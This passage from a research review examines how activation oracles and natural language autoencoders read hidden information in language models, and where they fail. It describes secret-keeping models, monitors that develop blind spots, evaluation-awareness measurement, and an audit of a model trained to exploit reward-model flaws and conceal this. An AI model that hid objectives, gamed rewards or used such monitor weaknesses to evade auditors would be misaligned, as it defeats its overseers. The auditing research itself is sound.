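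How strongly a correct answer suggests that the describer read the activations depends on whether a model with the same knowledge and the transcript, but no activations, would have given the same answer. Such a model would be unlikely to name a hidden word, so naming it correctly is good evidence of reading. Answering "Spain" for paella, or saying that Qwen is withholding facts about Tiananmen, is weaker evidence because the model would easily give the first answer and could give the second. The evidence is often weak, too, when the describer is asked whether the target model suspects that it is being tested. If the test looks artificial, any capable reader of the transcript can be led to say yes, whatever the target model has concluded.

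## Blind spots learned from a concept that is always present

The oracles that found secret words for Karvonen and colleagues were trained only on the original model, not on the models hiding the words. An auditor may have to train an oracle on the suspect model itself, because a model that picked up a hidden behavior in ordinary training may have no earlier version without it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Tobias Bersia and Tatiana Gaintseva, July 2026) found that training oracles on a model with a secret made them worse at finding that secret, even though the training gets them used to that model's activations.

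### Training on the secret-keeper

The target models play a word game in which they hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Cywiński and Ryd (2025) devised the game, and Karvonen's team also used it. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). Cooperative copies give hints, while strict copies also learn to refuse requests for the word. For each word and type, they trained one copy only on the game and another on an equal mix of the game and ordinary instruction-following.

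The oracles then trained on Karvonen's mixture of tasks, none of which requires naming a secret word. Every oracle had the same training data, and only the model that supplied the activations differed.

According to the paper's appendix, every oracle also started from ordinary Qwen3-8B, so it never played the game. An oracle built from a secret-keeper's weights could have inherited the habit of not saying the word. Elsewhere, Bersia and Gaintseva describe an oracle as a copy of the model it reads, which would leave that possibility open, but the appendix is more specific.

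To test an oracle, they gave it the activations over a target's reply and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" These are the shares of exact answers for cooperative models trained only on the game, averaged over the five words:

| What the target was doing | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracle trained on a different secret | Oracle trained on the same secret |
|---|---|---|---|
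| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Responding to a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Responding to a request to think of the word silently | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Giving a fixed neutral reply | 68% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row is the paper's main result, although the paper's caption describes those figures as averages over all conditions. Training on any secret-keeper lowered the oracles' scores on hints by 23 percentage points, and training on the same secret lowered them by another 36.

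Hints are an easy test because an oracle could recover the text of a good hint and guess the word from it. A fixed reply such as "Okay, got it" contains no clue, yet the oracle trained on the original model still found the word 68% of the time. Almost all the other oracles failed on fixed replies, whichever secret they had trained on, so that row mostly shows a general loss. The comparison is clearer with the copies that had also trained on ordinary instructions. On neutral replies from those copies, the three kinds of oracle scored 84%, 33% and 15%, so the specific loss also appears when the text contains no clue.

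### One word at a time

For all five secret words, the oracle trained on the same word did worse than each of the four oracles trained on other words when tested on hints from the cooperative models trained only on the game. The oracle trained on "leaf" scored 14% on hints for that word, while the others scored between 31% and 67%.

Oracles trained on the same secret they were tested on often missed the concept, not just the forbidden word. When Bersia and Gaintseva also accepted close associates, such as "tree" for "leaf", these oracles scored 51%, compared with 86% for oracles trained on other secrets. An oracle that had learned to play the game itself should have produced many near-synonyms, which would have counted as correct.

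In another experiment, a single target model hid both "leaf" and "moon". The table shows the average probability each oracle assigned to the two words when the target gave a hint.

| Oracle trained on | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| A model hiding "leaf" | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| A model hiding "moon" | 0.069 | 0.143 |

The leaf oracle gave "leaf" a lower probability than "moon", but the moon oracle also gave "moon" the higher probability, contrary to Bersia and Gaintseva's statement that each oracle gave its own training word the lower one. Because "leaf" was harder for every oracle, it is better to compare each word's probability with its value in the first row. Training on "leaf" lowered the probability of "leaf" by 82% and that of "moon" by 25%. Training on "moon" lowered the probability of "moon" by 55% and left that of "leaf" about the same. The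 blind spot therefore depends on what the oracle was trained on and doesn't extend to everything the target hides.

### Where the word gets lost

An oracle could fail because the word never reaches its internal computation, or because the word does reach it but the oracle doesn't turn it into an answer. Bersia and Gaintseva argue for the second explanation with three kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others.

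They first trained probes on the oracles' own activations to identify which of the five words the target was hiding. On hints, a probe at layer 33 of 36 in the leaf oracle was right 93% of the time, compared with 94% for the oracle trained on the original model. This is weak evidence that information about "leaf" itself survives in the leaf oracle. The accuracy covers all five words, so if the oracle reads the other four, a probe can identify "leaf" by elimination. The probes also used activations averaged over the oracle's written answer and could have picked up the words in it. The probes at layer 4 must have relied on those words, since they were right 98% of the time and, according to the appendix, the target's activations enter the oracle only at layer 18.

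The second kind of evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that applies a model's output step to an earlier layer and ranks every token in the vocabulary by its resulting score. In the early layers, the word ranked about the same in oracles with and without a blind spot. The ranks diverged around the middle of the network, and the difference grew sharply towards the end. At layer 33, the median rank of "leaf" on hints was 3 in the oracle trained on the original model, between 15 and 367 in the oracles trained on other secrets, and 8,788 in the leaf oracle.

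The strongest evidence comes from switching off part of what the oracles learned in training. Each oracle is ordinary Qwen3-8B plus trained updates to the weights of every layer. Bersia and Gaintseva switched off these updates in one block of six layers at a time, left them on in the rest, and measured the probability of the secret word on 20 hints per oracle. The middle columns below are calculated from the ratios they report. The last column comes from a larger set of about 300 hints.

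| Word | Same-secret oracle, intact | Updates off in layers 12–17 | Updates off in layers 18–23 | Oracle trained on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| flag | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| leaf | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| moon | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| wave | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Switching off the updates in layers 18 to 23 roughly doubled the average probability and worked best for every word except "book". The probabilities for "flag" and "moon" came close to those of the oracle trained on the original model, but the probability for "leaf" recovered less than a third of its loss. Switching off the updates in the first six layers reduced the probability to almost zero, presumably because the oracle needs them to do its task at all.

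An oracle can't recover a word that never reached it, so this supports the view that the information was available and later processing discarded it. The intervention doesn't show that layers 18 to 23 contain only the specific blind spot, because training on any secret-keeper also caused a general loss and the published ablation covers only each oracle's own word. If the same change also improved an oracle's reading of other words, part of the gain would come from reversing the general loss.

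### A likely cause

Bersia and Gaintseva did not test why the blind spot forms. The most plausible explanation is an inference: a feature that is constant in training and never needed for the reference answers is safe to disregard. Write a secret-keeper's activation on text x as

v = u(x) + k

where u(x) varies with the text and k is a constant component related to the secret word. Because k is the same in every training example, it can't help the oracle predict which answer belongs to which activation, so cross-entropy gives no reward for reading it.

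Putting k into words would even raise the loss slightly. Suppose that k initially raises the probability of "leaf" as the next token from 0.1% to 2%. The reference almost never contains "leaf", so the extra probability adds about 0.03 bits per token to the loss, which the oracle can avoid by learning to lower "leaf" whenever k is present. Since k is always present during training, nothing teaches the oracle to stop lowering "leaf" when a hint makes the word relevant. An oracle trained on the moon model does not learn to lower "leaf".

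*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* supports this idea because it found a constant trace in narrowly fine-tuned models, including six secret-keepers. Both that trace and the blind spot were weaker when the fine-tuning included unrelated data. When half of the cooperative models' fine-tuning data was ordinary, oracles trained on other secrets named the word on 73% of hints and oracles trained on the same secret named it on 66%, a gap of 7 points instead of 36.

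The results on unrelated questions fit this explanation less well. If the word is always present, it should be detectable there, but no oracle named it. Bersia and Gaintseva found a faint trace when they subtracted the original model's average activation from the secret-keeper's and applied the logit lens to the difference. Out of about 152,000 tokens, "moon" ranked around 350th, "wave" and "leaf" around 700th and "flag" around 3,800th. "Book" ranked around 47,000th, compared with about 75,000th for shuffled labels. Yet the book oracle also had a clear blind spot: it scored 45% on hints, while the others averaged 78%. Either k needn't resemble the word's own token or the explanation is incomplete. Measuring k on the oracle's training texts and removing it before training would test the explanation directly.

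If the inference is right, natural language autoencoders should have the same weakness when they train on the suspect model. Their reconstructor can store k in the constant vector that it adds to every output, so a description gets no extra reward for mentioning k. The sentence about Carthage disappeared from descriptions during training for a similar reason, although in that case the constant was in the text. In a post summarising their work, Bersia and Gaintseva list these autoencoders among the tools for which the effect is unknown. Torrielli and colleagues recovered secret words using describers that had trained only on the original models.

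Further training on hidden words does not always harm describers. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reinforcement learning on activation differences made describers better at recovering the secrets of held-out models. The secret is a large part of what the describer has to describe in such a difference.

### Saying nothing despite the evidence

These oracles leave something unsaid despite evidence for it in the activation, whereas a describer that follows its prior says something without such evidence. A describer gives a stock answer when P(c | v, q) is high for every v, and it omits c when that probability is low for every v. The blind spots nearly fit the second case, for a single word.

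Omissions are harder to notice than invented details, because a missing secret leaves nothing to check against the transcript. The oracle still answers, often confidently. In one set of hints about "leaf", the leaf oracle gave its preferred token an average probability of 86% and "leaf" only 28%. Uncertainty gave no consistent warning either, since the same-secret oracles were on average more uncertain than the oracle trained on the original model on hints, but less uncertain on neutral replies.

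A related omission occurs in a model that was not trained to describe activations. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a vector for a concept such as "love" to the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during one turn of a conversation. They removed it before the next turn, then asked the model whether someone had injected a concept. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The logit lens nevertheless showed a clear difference between runs with and without the injection, which peaked around layers 58 to 62 of 64 and shrank in the last two or three layers. When the prompt included a document on how a model might detect such changes, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, with 0.8% false positives.

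The model therefore had usable evidence that its default answer didn't reflect, and a different prompt brought some of it out. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so it isn't a general remedy. Still, a different question might have recovered more from the blind oracles, because Bersia and Gaintseva always asked for the secret word in the same way.

### Models that refuse, and other limits

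The effect almost disappears for strict models, which in this respect are closer to a model that conceals something from an auditor. When the researchers asked the strict models trained only on the game for a hint, the oracle trained on the original model found the word 44% of the time. Oracles trained on other secrets scored 39%, and those trained on the same secret scored 37%. For "wave", the same-secret oracle scored 29%, higher than the others' average of 24%. When the researchers demanded the word, these models refused more than 90% of the time, and no oracle ever named it. A blind spot is hard to detect when even the best available oracle has such low accuracy.

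All the targets and oracles come from one model, Qwen3-8B, and the secrets are five common nouns added through narrow fine-tuning. A real hidden objective might be present only in certain situations. By the reasoning above, an oracle would then be less likely to treat it as background, but the oracle's training might also include too few examples for it to learn to report the objective. In ordinary training, the closest match to these secrets would be a disposition that affects nearly everything a model processes, such as a constant tendency to please its user. Nobody has yet tested whether an oracle trained on such a model would miss that disposition.

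## Tests that separate reading from guessing

A describer can produce a correct description by reading the activation, by guessing, or by working it out from recovered text. To tell which it did, researchers have to change what the describer receives, or give the same task to something that isn't a describer, and compare the results.

### Seven controls

| What goes in | What the researcher compares | False success it reveals | What it misses |
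|---|---|---|---|
| The question, with no activation | Scores with and without the activation | Stock answers and answers that the question suggests | Guesses based on a topic the describer read correctly |
| An activation from another input | Scores with the matching and the other activation | The same, without an empty input that the describer never met in training | Guesses from the topic, unless both inputs share it |
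| The text and the question, for a model without activations | That model's score and the describer's | Answers that anyone with the transcript could give | Whether the describer read the text from the activation |
| Text that another model reconstructs from the activation, then the question | Answers from the reconstruction and the describer's | Answers that text inversion is enough to produce | Whether the describer really works this way |
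| The activation, for a trained probe | The probe's score and the describer's | Correct claims about things the activation may not contain | Whether the target model uses the information |
| Activations over identical words after different earlier text | Whether the answer changes as it should | Answers based only on the words at that point | Recovery of the earlier text |
| Activations from a model that has learned facts the describer never saw | The describer's answers and those facts | Answers from the describer's own knowledge | Constant traces left by narrow fine-tuning |

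How a researcher removes the activation can determine the test's result. A describer always trained with a vector at the placeholder may write nonsense without one, and its normal score then looks like evidence of reading, even if it was guessing. Injecting the average activation disrupts the describer less. A stricter method is to train a second describer without activations, which shows how well a describer can score from its prior alone.

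A text-only model can also do worse than an oracle because it hasn't been trained on the task. Bauer and colleagues trained one on the same objective as their oracle, with the preceding text in place of the activations. In an early run it performed about as well as the oracle, though they aren't confident enough in the result to call it strong evidence. Even a reliable tie would be hard to interpret, because the text-only model starts as a copy of the target and recomputes much the same activations as it processes the text. A tie would mean that an auditor with the transcript gains nothing from the oracle, but the oracle could still show which positions hold a piece of information.

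### Putting a number on the mismatch

The second control is easy to turn into a measurement. Let a be the correct answer to question q, v the matching activation and v′ an activation from another input. The separation is

S = ln p(a | v, q) − ln p(a | v′, q)

in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose a describer gives the correct answer a probability of 0.60 with the matching activation. If it gives 0.55 with the other activation, S is ln(0.60/0.55), or 0.09 nats, and the activation made almost no difference. If it gives 0.10, S is ln(0.60/0.10), or 1.79 nats. A researcher who reported only the 0.60 would rate the two describers equally.

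The result depends heavily on the choice of v′. The describer in the earlier word-problem example reads only the theme and names the girl Alice 20% of the time. If the mismatched activation comes from a football report, the probability of "Alice" might be 0.1%, which would make S ln(0.20/0.001), or 5.3 nats. That whole score comes from reading the topic, since the describer has not read the name. If the mismatched activation instead comes from a word problem about a girl called Emma, the probability of "Alice" is again 20%, and S is 0.

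The separation, S, can also be large because the wrong activation misleads the describer. If a describer assigns the correct answer a probability of 25% with no activation, 25% with the matching activation and 5% with the wrong one, S is 1.61 nats even though the matching activation didn't help. S should therefore be reported alongside the describer's score with no activation.

With the paired sources that Lek and colleagues used, a description earns no credit for identifying only the topic. Their version of S compares the judge's probability for the correct answer given the matching description with its probability given the description of the paired source, which they call a hard negative. For "Alice lent Bob a book", the hard negative would describe "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only the lending of a book scores zero because it fits both sentences equally well.

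Across 658 pairs, separation on three open models was roughly 0.6 to 1.1 nats after the warm start and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within the first few hundred updates. Lek and colleagues split the total into two parts:

| Part of the separation | After the warm start | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the matching description over none | 0.19–0.29 nats | 0.31–0.49 nats |
| Penalty from the hard negative, compared with none | 0.44–0.83 nats | 0.91–1.86 nats |

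The penalty accounts for most of the total, but it is not evidence separate from the gain. The judge chooses between the same two answers with either description, so the probability it gives "Alice" with Bob's description is one minus the probability it gives "Bob". Because each text in a pair serves in turn as the target, the total is the average of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability for the right answer with a matching description. At p = 0.8, the gain is 0.47, the penalty is 0.92 and the total is 1.39.

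The gain is easier to interpret than the penalty because it cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the penalty has no upper limit and grows quickly as the judge becomes confident. Late in training, the descriptions achieved between 45% and 71% of the maximum gain, which is good evidence that they convey more than a topic. But some paired texts are less similar than the two sentences about the book, and some questions concern language or tone, so a high score doesn't mean that the describer reliably reads who did what.

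### When a probe finds what the description leaves out

If a description omits something, the describer may have failed to report it or the activation may not have contained it. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* (Sood) used probes to distinguish these explanations for two released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. The target model answered each opinion question twice, once plainly and once with pressure towards one option, such as a statement that most people in a recent survey chose (C). Sood counted the model as swayed if its answer moved to the suggested option. The NLA described the activation at the last token of the prompt that included the pressure.

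A simple classifier then used the words of the descriptions to make predictions about questions it had not trained on. On survey questions, it predicted the model's answer with an AUC of at least 0.98 and the direction of the pressure with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.92 where Sood could measure it. It predicted whether the pressure had changed the answer with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.60. When Sood paired the descriptions with outcomes from other trials, the AUC was about 0.50.

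The description's small lead over chance (an AUC of 0.50) probably came from the answer alone, which is a clue because a swayed model always ends on the suggested option. With the survey statement, the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.579 and the description gave 0.577. A probe on the same activations reached 0.859, or 0.765 when restricted to a single dimension, so the activations held information that the description didn't convey. When the pressure came from a fictional person's stated preference, the probe reached only 0.683, so there was less usable information to report.

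The comparison shows that the activation contained the information needed to answer the question, but it doesn't show that probes are better monitors, because only the probe had labelled examples of exactly this question. Nor does it show that the model keeps a record of having been swayed. The probe may have found a sign of how weakly the model held its original view, which would also predict whether pressure succeeds.

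Sood also tested the judge model meant to grade the descriptions. The judge received one description from a swayed trial and one from an unswayed trial, and had to pick the swayed one. Sood planted a word that occurred only in the swayed descriptions, so a judge that noticed it could score perfectly. The judge was right 43.0% of the time for the Qwen NLA and 70.5% for the Gemma one. This test may be unfair, because a judge that sees one pair at a time can notice the odd word without knowing which side it marks. It was still sensible to stop using the judge, because its failure to find a signal is weak evidence about the description if nobody has shown that it can find one.

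### AObench

Bauer and colleagues collected several of these controls in AObench, a public set of eleven tests for activation oracles. Some tests use the target model's ordinary reasoning. The oracle has to name the subject of a problem, give the numbers in a sum, explain why the model is about to backtrack, or predict the answer the model would give if interrupted. Others use models with a secret word or particular instructions. Separate tests check whether answers are specific and whether they contain obvious fabrications.

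The most direct test of reading takes activations over exactly the same tokens in different contexts, gives them to the oracle, and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that relies on the visible words fails. An oracle can pass by recovering the earlier text from the activations, or by giving different answers that are both wrong. The test therefore separates reading from guessing, but doesn't show whether the oracle read the model's conclusions or only its input.

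The original oracle recipe scored 0.244 over the whole benchmark, on a scale where 0 is chance, and the best recipe Bauer and colleagues found scored 0.435. Specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so answers were still often vague. A combined score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. That score averages four tests, including those on numbers and missing information, so it isn't the share of answers free of invented details.

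AObench is useful for comparing oracles because chance and a bias towards "No" affect it less than they affect raw accuracy. It can't measure how much of a score comes from text inversion. Bauer and colleagues chose tasks they thought would be hard to solve from text, but they still call this confound the main difficulty in evaluating oracles.

### CHIVE

A stricter test is whether a description helps predict what the target model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Adam Karvonen and three co-authors built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to measure this. CHIVE finds odd behaviour in responses to real prompts, edits the prompts, samples new responses and records how often the behaviour recurs.

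In one case, Gemma-3-27B's explanation of a short function wrongly gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". After the pipeline renamed them "a" and "b", the error dropped from 26 of 30 responses to 1. The resulting test item pairs a description of the edit with a question about the probability that it changes the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Items count as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if at most 15.

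A strong language model makes the prediction, either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations. These are the AUCs on 1,294 items about Gemma-3-27B:

| Predicting model | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
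| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, and allowing more tool calls or token positions didn't change it.

Karvonen's team looked for the reason in the NLA's descriptions. In 479 items where the edit changed the behaviour, the descriptions often mentioned both the altered feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only three items. Weaker hints of a causal link appeared in 47% of these items and in 30% of the items where the edit had no effect. The hints therefore carry some information, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUC by only 0.001.

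The descriptions also pushed Opus towards answering that an edit would do nothing. With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% where it didn't, so the two effects roughly cancelled. In one case, a user asked about goals that Twitch streamers set, and Gemma called a tool with the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of another tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

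A describer could read every activation perfectly and still add nothing on CHIVE if the transcript already contains what it reports, so CHIVE doesn't measure reading itself. The causes that CHIVE tests are features of the prompt, which gives the transcript-only predictor a natural advantage. Nobody knows how far above 0.81 a perfect tool could score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. The results suggest that current describers don't help explain behaviour whose causes are visible in the prompt. This is compatible with the oracles' success on fine-tuned secrets, which are absent from the prompt.

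### Checking one claim at a time

An auditor usually wants to know whether a particular sentence is reliable. Hiskias Dingeto examined this for the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. The method changes one specific claim to a false alternative, leaves the rest of the description alone and measures how much the reconstruction suffers. It uses a score on which 0 is the average similarity to an activation from another input and 1 is a perfect rebuild:

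r = (cos − floor) / (1 − floor)

Whole descriptions scored 0.84. Changing a specific claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of 1,517 claims. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. The score hardly changed when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions, but it collapsed when he masked the content words, so the reconstructor depends on the general subject and very little on individual facts.

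The claim test may have missed claims that the describer did read from the activation, so the 2.1% result doesn't show that the other 98% were guesses. In a separate control, reconstruction detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the claim test were equally insensitive, the true share would be about 7.5%. A probe also recovered specific facts from the activations with only about 6% accuracy after a correction for chance, compared with 18% for the gist. Many of the claims were therefore probably about details that the activation didn't hold.

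To study false claims that affect the reconstruction, Dingeto trained small NLAs on stories made from templates, so he knew the exact content of every activation. In all five standard runs, the describer and the reconstructor developed false wording that the reconstruction relied on. He then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never been exposed to that describer's output. The share of affected claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their influence. Swapping the reconstructor therefore reveals a private code between the describer and its original reconstructor. It wouldn't reveal a false claim that would help any reconstructor, such as one about the letters in "BANANA" for a problem about plates.

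Another way to check a claim is to see whether a probe contradicts it. In the template stories, every claim that a confident probe contradicted was false, but this caught only 27 of the 733 false claims, because most of the content was too faint for the probe to be confident. The method also requires a probe for each kind of claim, so it can't check claims of an unexpected kind.

Asking the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers agree takes less work. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a hidden word ten times and kept only answers that at least eight samples agreed on. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases passed the filter. A stock answer such as "10" for every sum would also pass, so the filter is only reliable when the oracle is also tested with a mismatched activation.

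### Editing a description and steering the model

The controls so far compare words with words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions have predictable consequences for the target model, as in their edit of the carrot couplet's description. If d′ is the edited version of description d, they replace the model's activation h with

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(d′) − R(d)

The number α sets the strength. In the couplet, the model stopped using "rabbit" as a rhyme once α reached 0.5, but fewer than 80% of the completions then ended in "mouse" or "house". Replacing the whole activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited description did not change Opus 4.6's behaviour, although it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 in a layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

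Since the edited description contains the word "mouse", the vector might just make that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd integer. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers took descriptions of the token that closes the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered with the average of five resulting vectors. The model always answered with a number, and gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. The edit mentions no particular answer, so the vector must have affected something before the choice of number. The setting is fragile, and the team could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

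These results are evidence that the reconstructor turns ordinary English into directions that the target model uses. They are weaker evidence about the description that the researchers started with. Whatever d and d′ have in common largely cancels in Δ, including the invented white jacket in the description of the couplet, so a description full of false claims could steer just as well. A useful control would be to make the same change of words in a description of an unrelated activation. If the resulting vector steered the model equally well, the experiment would show that the reconstructor works but provide no evidence about what the describer had read.

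### A measure that moves in the predicted direction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked indirectly whether a model suspects it is being tested, using three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion rather than only making the test more realistic. For each transcript, they ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. A model graded the descriptions, and its grades matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

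The first test of the measure compared evaluations with real use. In ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 transcripts counted as aware of being tested, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own output. The second test changed the model's activations using a vector for being tested. On all six evaluations, adding the vector raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure. In the third test, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences were within the noise.

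The rates mean little on their own, because a transcript counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, 39% of transcripts would count as aware. An error rate of only about 0.08% per description would produce the 4% found in coding sessions. The sampling can also miss awareness. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only to compare conditions.

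The first and third comparisons changed the text as well as the supposed belief. A describer that recovered some benchmark formatting and inferred a test from it would have produced the same pattern, and so might a model that saw only the transcript. The team speculates that one activation gives a describer less room for such inferences than a full transcript would. Steering provides better evidence of reading, because the researchers put the signal directly into the activations. It shows that the describer can report a representation of testing when one is present, but it doesn't resolve Šekrst and Geld's objection that, without steering, the descriptions may reflect a test's format instead of a belief about being tested.

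### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

The most practical test is whether descriptions help an auditor find a known problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Those researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 such flaws, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

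An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew of these flaws as a documented phenomenon. Agents that had an NLA and could talk to the model could find this root cause without access to the training data. The NLA also helped agents that had all of the data. It did not help agents that could search only the part of the data with the invented study, because a search for "reward model" turned up the documents almost at once. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks the agents found.

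This is stronger evidence that the NLA is useful than that it reads activations. The describer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information about the Oxford study. Some of its descriptions mentioned the study even for generic prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training drew out the model's hidden knowledge, which is valuable to an auditor wherever it comes from. Giving the same describer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how much its descriptions depend on the activations. The effect of layer choice suggests some dependence, since descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual flaws but not the concept of reward-model bias.

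An audit result is also more impressive when an agent without the NLA rarely thinks of the right explanation. Karvonen's team wrote short accounts of four strange or notable behaviours that Anthropic had investigated with NLAs, left out the causes, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 for five guesses in each attempt. For every behaviour and both models, the cause that the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The team knew the causes when writing the accounts and may have hinted at them unintentionally.

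Descriptions that contain many false claims can still be useful to an auditor who can test them. If each lead from an NLA has an independent 10% chance of being right, the probability that at least one of 20 is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The auditing agent could test its leads by asking the model for a recipe and checking whether chocolate appeared. The predictors in CHIVE had to judge the descriptions without running the experiment, and the descriptions didn't help them. An auditor who reads that a model secretly suspects a test is closer to the predictors' position, because no question to the model settles whether the claim is true.

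## Changes to the training data and the reward

Controls can reveal that a describer is guessing, but they don't prevent it. To prevent guessing, researchers have changed the examples they train describers on and what they reward.

### Questions that the activation can answer

Bauer and colleagues replaced LatentQA with questions that follow two principles. Solvability means the activation should contain the answer, so that the oracle doesn't learn to invent one. Targetedness means the oracle shouldn't be able to get the answer by recovering nearby text.

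They started from reasoning that the target model had written. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part, which the oracle had to answer from activations over the first. They told Sonnet to make the question hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. For instance, if the model was about to abandon algebra and check a last digit, the question might be which method comes next.

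Using this dataset in the original recipe, with no other changes, raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310, averaged over three training runs. The answers also became more specific and followed instructions better.

Sonnet had no access to the activations, however, so it was guessing at both properties. If the target model hadn't settled on its next step, the activation lacks the answer, and training on the question still teaches the oracle to guess. The second principle also has a gap, because an oracle that starts as a copy of the target could recover the first part of the reasoning, continue it, and often get the right answer even if the target hadn't planned that step. A probe and a text-only copy of the target could screen out both kinds of question before training, but nobody appears to have tried this on a training set.

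Bauer's team also changed the text used for predicting neighbouring tokens from web pages to the target model's own reasoning. On web pages, guessing the next words well mostly requires knowing the previous ones. When the target model wrote the text itself, its activations are more likely to contain preparation for what follows. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* had suggested training on reasoning for much the same reason. This change alone raised the score only to 0.274, possibly because too much of the reasoning was about mathematics.

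*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), by contrast, uses text inversion as the first stage of training. An adapter learns to turn one activation into vectors from which a frozen language model can reconstruct the input text. The adapter and the language model then train together on questions. With Qwen3-4B as the target model, answers to factual questions scored 0.233 for overlap with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.200 for LatentQA and 0.129 for an activation oracle. The methods differ in more than this first stage, so it may not account for the whole improvement. The test questions were also about the input text, so learning to reconstruct that text was direct practice for them, whereas an auditor looking for something the text doesn't reveal needs a verbalizer trained differently.

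Changing the training data can improve an oracle on one task and make it worse on others. Karvonen and colleagues reported that larger and more varied datasets improve oracles. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) replaced an existing oracle training mixture with examples designed for a model that reads transcripts. The AUC for detecting reward hacking, where a model games its score instead of doing the task, rose from 0.808 to 0.950. But the AUC fell on the other four tests, including from 0.829 to 0.763 on sycophancy, and the average fell from 0.849 to 0.817.

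### More layers, more positions and a stronger signal

Several changes give the describer more of the target model's state, because it can't report information it doesn't receive. Bauer and colleagues found that the best single layer for Qwen3-8B was the 22nd of 36, and that using five neighbouring layers together worked better. In a workshop abstract of the same work, however, they described multi-layer input as a negative result that lowered the training loss without much benefit in evaluations. Using several layers probably does help a little, but a well-chosen single layer provides much of the benefit.

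Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on activations from 28 layers at once. They had noticed that their ordinary NLA named some secret words more reliably from early layers than from layer 24, the only layer it had trained on. The multi-layer NLA named those words more reliably than the ordinary one and did about as well or better on the other tests. Its reconstructor still had to rebuild only layer 24, so information from another layer earned a reward only if it helped rebuild layer 24. Having the reconstructor rebuild five layers instead brought no clear benefit.

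In Bauer's experiments, using activations from more token positions reduced invented details roughly in proportion to the number of positions. It also makes the source text easier to copy. Bazzani and Mossing's NLA with 12 positions quoted long runs of the source. A reconstructor given only those last 12 tokens, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. An NLA could therefore get most of its reward by copying those tokens.

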